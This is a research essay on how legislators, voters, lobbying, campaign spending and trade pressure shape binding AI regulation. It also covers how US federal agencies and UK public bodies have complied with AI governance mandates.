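A survey of state legislators in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, came closer to separating binding standards from gentler measures than a question about whether government should regulate AI. The researchers began the survey in December 2021 and emailed all 7,355 state legislators, whose staff could answer for them. Offices in 44 states sent 129 responses, a response rate of about 2%. No one from California or Texas answered, and 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The researchers received no specific funding for the work.

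The sample resembles the full population of legislators fairly well in sex, chamber and years of service, which is somewhat reassuring. The main worry remains that the few offices willing to complete a survey about AI were probably more interested in AI than the rest. The questionnaire's introduction also gave examples of AI such as spam filters, factory machinery and the diagnosis of skin cancer, so respondents weren't thinking of models that could break into computer systems by themselves.

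Respondents chose which of three views came closest to their own:

| Preferred approach | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government formally regulates AI | 67% | 38% |
| Government monitors, oversees and offers incentives, without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Companies regulate themselves, with little oversight | 0% | 8% |

Hardly anyone wanted to leave the matter to companies. Most of the disagreement was over whether government's role should be formally binding, and that question was already partisan in 2021 and 2022. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if the sample had been perfectly random, the margin of error would be around 14 points for Democrats and 10 for Republicans. But the figures are close to those from the 2022 local survey, where 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that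 government should regulate AI.

Other answers show how much depends on the question. Almost everyone, 96%, said that AI should be "carefully managed". When the choice was between regulating now and waiting until people knew more, 65% wanted to start now, with no significant difference between the parties. However, the party figures in the table imply that slightly under half of the whole sample preferred formal regulation. Some of those who wanted to start regulating immediately must have meant something softer. And when respondents ticked the types of bill they would like to see in their state, only 45% chose one requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products, which was the nearest thing on the list to an evaluation mandate. (People tend to tick fewer items on a long list than they would accept if asked about each, so 45% may be a bit low.)

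Support for that bill did not differ significantly by party, but Republicans were significantly less likely than Democrats, by about 31 points, to favour giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. An official could therefore support a duty on companies but oppose hiring the staff to enforce it.

### Four bills and what made them partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI bills that became law between 2019 and 2022, using votes, testimony and recordings of debates. These records are better evidence of behaviour than a survey because the legislators had to vote. The researchers identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool the bill uses, who lobbies and testifies, and which established policy area the bill seems to belong to.

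Idaho's 2019 bill covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. As introduced, it required proof that these tools were free of bias. Opponents replied that racial bias in the software was only a theoretical problem and that the existing bail system was already unfair. The sponsor, a Republican, shifted to arguing that the public at least needed to see how the tools worked, and he agreed to drop the proof requirement. The Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed the amended bill, which required the tools to be open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

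The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, helped to draft the bill because the software threatened their business. This fits Stigler's account of regulation, since an established industry obtained a rule against a new competitor. A unanimous vote for an AI rule in a Republican state is therefore not necessarily evidence of concern about AI.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties and the Chamber of Commerce supported it. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for employers that relied on AI alone to choose applicants for in-person interviews. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one of its Republican defenders described it as "dipping our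 toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Requiring employers to report to the state as well as inform applicants was a modest change, but the amendment addressed racial discrimination, whereas the original law had addressed privacy.

Colorado is the most useful comparison because its legislature considered two bills in consecutive years. The 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for their use of the technology. It was stricter than the 2021 bill but won more Republican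 votes. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry trade association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the academics and partly to the inclusion of schools, which kept the facial recognition bill from looking like another fight about policing. They call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that a bill's supporters look for the policy area where it will meet the least resistance. The bills also differed in whom they regulated, which could explain at least as much. The insurance bill imposed duties on private companies, which were established, well organised and present at the hearings. The facial recognition bill mainly restricted public bodies, and the companies selling to them had little experience of lobbying. If that was the reason,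 the facial recognition bill's success is a poor guide to how legislators would treat binding duties on today's AI developers, which lobby heavily.

The four cases don't show which of these explanations is right, because the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area all changed together. The researchers also looked only at bills that passed, leaving out those that failed because of partisan conflict, so the cases probably make agreement look easier than it was.

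They do offer a plausible explanation of why the parties agree on weak rules first. Republicans may accept a notification duty because it costs business little and implies that the state approves of the technology. Democrats may accept it because nothing stronger would pass, or because they hope to build on it later. Jacobson and colleagues call this a possible "pseudo-consensus", which lasts until someone proposes the next step. They think opportunities for cooperation have become rarer since 2022, as lobbying has become better coordinated and the proposed tools stronger. This is compatible with the rise in Republican support that Hatz and colleagues found in 2023, because an official can agree more strongly that government should regulate AI and still oppose a particular bill.

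### An experiment by email

Surveys record what officials say, but *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured a very small action they took. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the country. Each office received one of six randomly assigned messages, with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December.

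Each of the six messages paired one of three kinds of content with one of two framings. The content was a narrative, expert information, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing emphasised either technological competition or ethical implications. For example, the competition narrative described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics narrative told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert messages contained a more neutral fact sheet.

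The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the story, fact sheet or other material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives increased it by 34%. In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff give the effect of narratives as 30%. The difference between narratives and expert information was too small to show that either worked better.

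These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices engaged with the email. If 10% of the control group had engaged, for instance, the figures would have been 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with a narrative.

Legislators of both parties engaged with messages framed around ethics as much as with those framed around competition. Legislators engaged more with narratives and expert information in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information were also harder to reach.

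Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups reflect differences between the offices, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The sample was also close to the whole population of state legislators, which avoids the survey's 2% problem. The experiment's weaknesses are in its outcome measures. A staff member may have opened the email without the legislator hearing about it. The links also led to different content, and a story about a wrongful arrest may be more inviting than a think tank's website. The webinar is a fairer comparison on this point, since every group was invited to it.

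The experiment's main limitation is that it measured clicks rather than support for legislation. None of the messages asked legislators to support a law, and someone planning to oppose AI regulation might have clicked in order to prepare. The experiment shows what gets officials' attention, which is the beginning of the process Kingdon described, but not what happens afterward. Legislators were just as willing to read about ethical harm as about competition, for example, but Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that broad statements about ethics often fail to become specific policies in the wider American debate on AI policy. Schiff suggests that the available solutions may not have been technically feasible or politically acceptable, and that agencies may have lacked the room to adopt them.

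It's also unclear how well the result applies to other subjects. Penn State researchers found something similar when they emailed policymakers about substance use, according to *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025). Such tactics have worked less well in emails about climate change. Campaigners probably shouldn't assume that a moving story about an AI accident will work on legislators in 2026, who receive far more messages about AI than legislators did in 2021.

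### What congressional staff know

Some of the evidence on congressional staff comes from people who train and advise them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". The article reports that when Congress lacks its own expertise, briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap. This is journalism based on outside experts, and Hammond's organisation has a reason to stress the need for training because it runs programmes for such staff. Still, his account agrees with the local officials who said they felt poorly informed. It also suggests that companies may set the agenda partly by being the first to explain the subject.

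Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports before legislators abolished it in the 1990s. A team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over part of its work since 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says Congress could fund as much expertise as it liked but doesn't seem to want to. One reason he gives is that voters often believe Congress already has too many staff. This looks like a small case of blame avoidance, because a larger payroll is easy to attack and voters would have trouble seeing the benefit of better-informed legislation.

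### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would randomly assign officials to see either a binding AI rule or a voluntary alternative, then compare what they did next. A brief search found no such experiment. The experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz included government officials but concerned environmental programmes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a survey experiment to study whether people prefer public oversight of AI or private self-regulation, but their respondents were ordinary citizens in seven countries.

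Researchers could adapt the design of a recent climate policy study by Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026), in which local politicians in six Western countries received different versions of an invitation to a webinar on climate solutions. The study tested three possible barriers to learning about new policies rather than comparing stories with facts. The barriers were mistaken beliefs about what voters want, the time before a politician could claim credit, and doubts about the source of the information. The first two are directly relevant to the theories of blame avoidance and credit claiming.

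For AI, the invitation could offer some legislators a session on drafting a binding safety standard and others a session on negotiating voluntary commitments. Some in each group could also learn how voters in their district felt about AI regulation. If that information raised attendance only at the session on binding rules, it would suggest that fear of voters had been holding legislators back. Attending would take an hour, which demands more of a legislator than ticking a box in a survey but much less than voting for a law that a large local employer opposes.

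## Voters, lobbying and investment: data on political incentives

Legislators have reason to fear voters over AI only if voters want action and care enough to vote on the issue. Polls measure what voters want much better than whether it will affect their vote. Other data cover what companies spend on elections and lobbying, and what governments stand to gain or lose from AI investment and American trade policy. Most of this evidence shows that certain pressures correlate with officials' positions, but seldom that those pressures changed an official's mind.

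### What the public prefers

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. These proposals varied in the aim of a regulation (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop it (government or technology firms), and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

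The proposal's aim had the largest effect: safety proposals were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than innovation proposals, roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. These figures include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. A rough calculation suggests that people picked safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed, and government over firms only about 53% of the time when the rule-maker differed. The public therefore prefers public to private rule-making, but only weakly.

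Preferences varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Safety came first in every country except China, where the effect was not statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in China preferred national ones.

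Left-right ideology, measured by views on matters such as income equality and public ownership, made no difference to these choices, although American legislators differ by party. Well-educated, high-earning people in managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others, but a stronger preference for government over firms. Many officials belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

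The experiment doesn't show whether people want binding rules, because participants were asked who should develop a regulation, and a government can develop a voluntary code. It also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not frontier models. Gallup came closer to measuring support for binding rules in a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question included a drawback, but not one that respondents would notice in their own lives.

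### How much AI mattered in the midterms

The most quoted figure from the November 2026 elections comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS and AP reported similar results, but these don't confirm NBC's because the research firm SSRS conducted a single survey for all three and several other broadcasters (Boston 25 News, *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*).

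The 56% figure is middling by comparison with other issues, since voters could call any number of issues important. About nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), and CBS News (2026) found about the same for government corruption.

A different poll produced a far lower number. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His description suggests that respondents had to choose one main reason. Both results can be true, because AI can matter to most voters while being the top priority of almost none. Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health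 insurers and drug companies.

This means opposing AI regulation probably won't lose a legislator many votes by itself, but an electoral opponent can add it to a longer list of complaints, which would matter most in a close race.

### Data centres and model safety

The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, so it grouped voters worried about electricity bills with voters worried about models escaping human control. Other evidence suggests the first kind of worry was more common.

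The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The 40 wins were therefore not all new restrictions, although Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the number of restrictions passed at over 40. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that Ohio alone had 21 of the contests and that other trackers counted differently. The results don't represent the country, because most of the places that voted were already in dispute over data centres.

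A national survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), found that 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans. The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
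| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Even among the 13%, some were not thinking about model safety. Auditing frontier models would not save water, and an official can satisfy the other groups without regulating the models, by restricting where companies build or making them pay for their own electricity.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found a connection between voters' opinions of data centres and their opinions of AI. In the AP results, about six in ten voters thought that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. But that harm could include job losses and surveillance as well as dangerous models, so the polls don't show that the midterms were a mandate for frontier AI laws.

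It's also uncertain how much the issue changed votes. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition may have pushed people towards Democrats, or people who already leaned Democratic may have picked up their opposition from the party's campaigns. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

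### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of AI-funded political groups spent heavily on the midterms, largely through super PACs, which are American committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei back Public First, which wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

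| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Result of that primary | Lost | Won |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites a report in *Wired*. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, was one of those who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes her as the AI groups' largest general-election bet. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on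 her.

Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, both won House seats with Public First's help. Three candidates in different districts are too few to show whether writing an AI law helps or hurts a political career.

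Leading the Future's spending may have had effects that election results don't capture. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that the group was trying to intimidate legislators out of taking up AI safety at all. If she is right, its main effect would be to stop legislators from introducing bills, which spending records would not show. The defeat of Bores would then matter more as a warning to other legislators than as the loss of one seat.

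But OpenAI employees objected to it so strongly after the primary that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to fear voters on this issue more than they fear AI money.

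Campaign spending doesn't guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he ended up favouring state AI rules that its funders opposed. The group's spokesman pointed out, however, that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. This is the veto player argument applied to lobbying, because a group that wants to block a law has to persuade fewer legislators than a group that wants to pass one.

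### What lobbying records leave out

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported about $24 million in 2024. US law requires organisations to disclose how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on. They do not have to disclose whether they supported a bill or what they asked officials to change, so two companies lobbying for opposite outcomes can file almost identical reports.

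Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, of whom 13 named direct advocacy as a channel of industry influence, 10 named influence over academic research, and 9 named the management of information. These are informed opinions about how influence works and don't measure how much policy changed.

The case of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, shows why a decision that follows lobbying was not necessarily caused by it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues recount. The lobbying may have changed the decision, or the administration may already have been inclined to agree. When Democrats won Congress a year later and promised investigations, Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists. Companies direct their spending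 toward people who already hold power, so it is hard to tell from the spending alone who is influencing whom.

### Developers that ask for binding rules

Some developers have asked governments to regulate them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill before the governor signed it.

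The simplest explanation is that these companies think their technology is dangerous and that competition stops any one of them from being careful alone. This situation corresponds to the middle range of risk in the model by Han and colleagues. Anthropic's endorsement fits this explanation fairly well, because the company supported a specific legislative text that included penalties. But Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so it would have less to do to comply with the law than a rival without one.

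Another explanation is that companies want one national rule in place of many state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal pre-emption, so that federal policy would override state laws, and for a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. Leading the Future also supports a national framework. Companies that want less regulation overall can therefore still call for "federal regulation". Officials can assess such calls by checking whether the federal rule would be stricter than the state rules it replaced.

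The third explanation, that rules keep out smaller competitors, is more plausible for licensing than for California's law, because that law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies' private lobbying and their responses to stricter proposals are better evidence of their position than general appeals for regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In California, after the campaign group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and children, OpenAI proposed a competing one, and the two then agreed on a compromise. Several advocacy groups said the compromise would shield AI companies from liability. That sequence looks more like pre-emption in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's sense, except that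 a mild law takes the place of a voluntary scheme. In Mills's report, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One describes the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

A company can have more than one of these motives, and officials don't need to know which is strongest. They can judge the proposed text by what it would make the company do that it doesn't already do.

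### Investment and trade pressure

Data centres give politicians large investments to announce and sites to visit. The construction boom has been the main driver of American economic growth, according to the AP results article in Boston 25 News. Texas expects to host roughly a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030. Critics say the buildings raise electricity bills and create too few jobs to justify state incentives.

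Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, tried to respond to both pressures. In 2025 he said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) also reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. Abbott's reversal fits blame avoidance. His defeat doesn't show that voters punished him over data centres, because inflation and President Trump's unpopularity were hurting Republicans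 everywhere.

A safety standard for frontier models does not necessarily threaten investment in data centres. It applies to the company that develops or sells a model rather than to the site that houses the servers, so a data centre in Texas can serve a developer that California regulates. Ministers have more reason to worry if they hope to attract an AI laboratory, or if companies see a safety law as a sign of hostility to the whole industry.

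Governments outside the United States also have to weigh the risk of American retaliation. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burdened American technology companies. That August, he threatened countries that kept such measures with tariffs and chip export restrictions.

Canada provides the clearest case of pressure changing a policy. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada said it would rescind the tax to support the negotiations. The government gave this reason itself, which is much better evidence than a correlation. However, the policy was a tax on revenue rather than a safety standard, and Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. The same pressure does not move every government.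 Less than two weeks after the August threat, the European Commission fined Google almost €3 billion for abusing its position in online advertising.

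## Compliance records: agencies under AI rules that bind them

Government agencies bound by AI rules often have to post their responses online, so outsiders can check which ones complied. In the United States, most of these rules are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets.

### The Stanford audit

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compared agencies' responses to orders from two presidents. Most of the research team worked at Stanford University.

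In 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13859 required OMB to issue a memorandum by August on regulating AI. Forty "implementing agencies" then had to publish plans for acting consistently with the memorandum. Only five (12%, according to the audit) did so.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 led to a second OMB memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. It gave each agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, who would oversee the agency's use of AI and the risks involved, and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. Agencies that neither used nor expected to use the kinds of AI covered could instead publish a statement saying so. The 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the main departments, also had to set up AI governance boards.

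To count how many agencies complied, the researchers took an official list of 286 agencies and sub-agencies and removed those that no longer existed or that the memorandum didn't cover, which left 266. For each one, they checked the web address where OMB wanted agencies to post AI documents, then the government site AI.gov, then ordinary search results. They stopped searching on 20 October 2024, about four weeks after the plans were due.

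| Duty | Agencies counted | Complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan (2019 order) | 40 implementing agencies | 5 | 12% |
| Publish a plan or statement (2024 memorandum) | 35 large agencies | 30 | 86% |
| The same | 86 units, with sub-agencies counted under their parents | 55 | 64% |
| Name a chief AI officer publicly | 35 large agencies | 33 | 94% |
| The same | All 266 agencies and sub-agencies | 80 | 30% |

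The 35 large agencies are the 24 already mentioned and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees. All 24 published plans, five of them late. Only six of the other 11 published anything, three of them late.

The 12% and the 86% have different denominators because the 2019 requirement applied to 40 selected agencies, while the 2024 requirement applied to almost the whole executive branch. Dividing the 55 documents by all 266 agencies would give 21%, but that understates compliance because many small bureaus relied on their parent department's plan under the 2024 memorandum, and OMB never specified whether they needed their own. The 86%, however, leaves out the smaller agencies, which had more trouble complying.

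The improvement remains after allowing for this problem. Agencies published only five plans under the first order, so even if all five came from the 35 large agencies, 14% of those agencies would have published one.

The 30% figure for chief AI officers is a minimum, because some agencies may have given OMB a name without putting it on a website. Of the 80 officers the researchers found, 71 (89%) held another post, often as chief information officer. In interviews, some officers defended this on the grounds that deadlines were short, money was scarce, an insider already knew the agency's systems, and a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers in larger agencies were more likely to see the benefits of a dedicated post, since questions from Congress, auditors and journalists could take up much of their time. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from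 outside government, a computer science professor.

### Why the second mandate did better

The plans under the 2019 order covered how agencies would regulate AI that other people developed and used, whereas the plans under M-24-10 covered the agencies' own AI. An agency with little power over private companies had little to write under the 2019 order, and may have seen no reason to publish a page saying so.

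The first mandate was also badly timed. OMB issued its memorandum on 17 November 2020, fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump lost the election. Agencies had 180 days to produce their plans, so the deadline fell after Biden took office, when agency heads risked little by neglecting plans a former president had required. The second mandate's deadlines all fell while the president who ordered it was still in office.

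OMB also made the second mandate easier to follow and noncompliance easier to notice. It gave agencies a template and a standard web address, and AI.gov listed many of the results in one place. The chief AI officers probably helped too, because when a duty is assigned to a whole agency, it can easily happen that no one in particular takes responsibility for it.

Outside attention may have contributed. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had audited the earlier mandates in December 2022, and its *Tracking US AI Executive Order* reports that more agencies met their requirements after HAI began publishing a tracker. HAI was judging its own influence, though, and had no comparison group. ChatGPT had also made AI a much more prominent subject by 2024.

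All of these conditions changed together, so the audit cannot show how much each one mattered. The subject and timing of the 2019 mandate seem enough to explain its failure, even if officials had no particular objection to being bound. The figures are therefore poor evidence that agencies became more willing to accept AI rules between 2019 and 2024.

### Filing a plan and changing a practice

Agencies can file a plan without using AI any more safely. Thirteen of the 55 documents were statements that the agency had no relevant AI. The researchers scored the other 42 against 18 criteria, which they reconstructed from phrases that several agencies had copied from OMB's template. Thirty-seven plans mentioned an AI governance body. Only 14 described safeguards for generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

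Budget requests are stronger evidence of what agencies intended. About a third of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their requests for 2025. The Department of Defense requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, while other agencies' requests to support such officers averaged $270,000. Twenty agencies asked for staff to help these officers, and the requests outside Defense ranged from one to nine posts. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Some agencies may have paid for the work from general technology budgets, which Wang and colleagues could not see, but the sums requested don't suggest that many agencies expected to test their systems thoroughly.

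A few plans described real restrictions on staff. The Social Security Administration had blocked general access to outside generative AI services, and the State Department required a person to review all generative AI output. The audit did not check whether staff followed these rules. It warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules on paper comes before leadership, and the interviews suggested that short deadlines encouraged such behavior.

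The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has also found that agencies complete one-off tasks more reliably than continuing ones. Agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined on AI management and staffing, which were due by March 2024. But its December 2023 review of agencies' inventories of AI uses, which need regular updating as offices buy new systems, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of 20.

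### The 2026 deadline for high-impact uses

M-24-10 stayed in effect for a few months after Biden's order ended. In April 2025 Russell Vought, OMB's director, replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum kept the chief AI officers, compliance plans and annual inventories. However, according to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the officers were now to serve as "change agents and AI advocates".

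M-25-21 also kept a set of minimum practices for the riskiest uses. It calls an AI use "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as diagnosing a patient or identifying a criminal suspect. For these uses, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it afterwards
- train the people who operate it
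- provide human oversight
- offer a way to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. M-24-10 had set a similar deadline of December 2024 and allowed agencies to ask OMB for up to another year. The new memorandum has no provision for extensions, but its later deadline gave every agency sixteen months more than the original one.

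An agency can lawfully use a tool without following all the practices if it decides that the tool is not high-impact, runs it as a limited pilot, or obtains a waiver. A waiver requires a written finding that a practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency's chief AI officer grants the waiver, reports it to OMB within 30 days and reviews it every year. The same officer has to promote AI within the agency, and usually has another job running its technology. This is a serious conflict of interest, although OMB and the public learn about each waiver afterwards.

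FedScoop, a news site for federal technology officials, contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and examined their inventories. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do among the agencies described. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Withdrawing a tool is much better evidence that an agency has changed its practice than completing a form, because staff lose something they were using.

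NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring arrangements were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped classifying a records system as high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But they removed the duty to apply the minimum practices just as that duty took effect.

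The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and match their faces against a database. M-25-21 required agencies to document the practices and be ready to report them to OMB, so the departments' silence doesn't prove a breach. Homeland Security had also been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute. But agencies had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024, and nobody outside government could tell whether these departments had met them.

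FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it did not class as high-impact. Officials have reason to avoid waivers, since granting one means recording that a risky tool lacks a safeguard and defending that choice every year. They can avoid the annual defence by calling the tool low-risk. Weaver's theory of blame avoidance would predict this preference, so a low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance.

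Even an agency that wants to comply may find the testing difficult. Jeni Tennison chairs a panel that advises the British government's digital service on responsible AI. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), she says the answers of large language models are hard to evaluate, especially when a public body has no set of questions that people have already answered well. Without such a set, an agency could report that it had tested a chatbot and still not know how often the chatbot was wrong.

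### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires public bodies to disclose how and why they use algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. It does not require them to test a tool or stop using it, so it is much less demanding than the American minimum practices.

The government introduced the standard as a voluntary measure in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central government would have to comply. Computer Weekly reported that public bodies had published only seven records by March 2024, and that eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, that they were "always or usually compliant".

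Publication sped up gradually after the announcement. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, counted 33 records in January 2025. According to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*, the committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 by April 2026.

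Public bodies published about seven records in more than two years under a voluntary standard, and well over a hundred in the next two years. The mandate is the most likely reason for the increase, but the total is an imperfect measure of its effect because it includes records from councils and devolved governments, which the mandate does not bind. Officials had also improved the template and helped departments fill it in.

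The start was slow partly because the government took until December 2024 to publish its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, which set out which bodies and tools the standard covered. Until then, a department could reasonably have been unsure what it had to publish.

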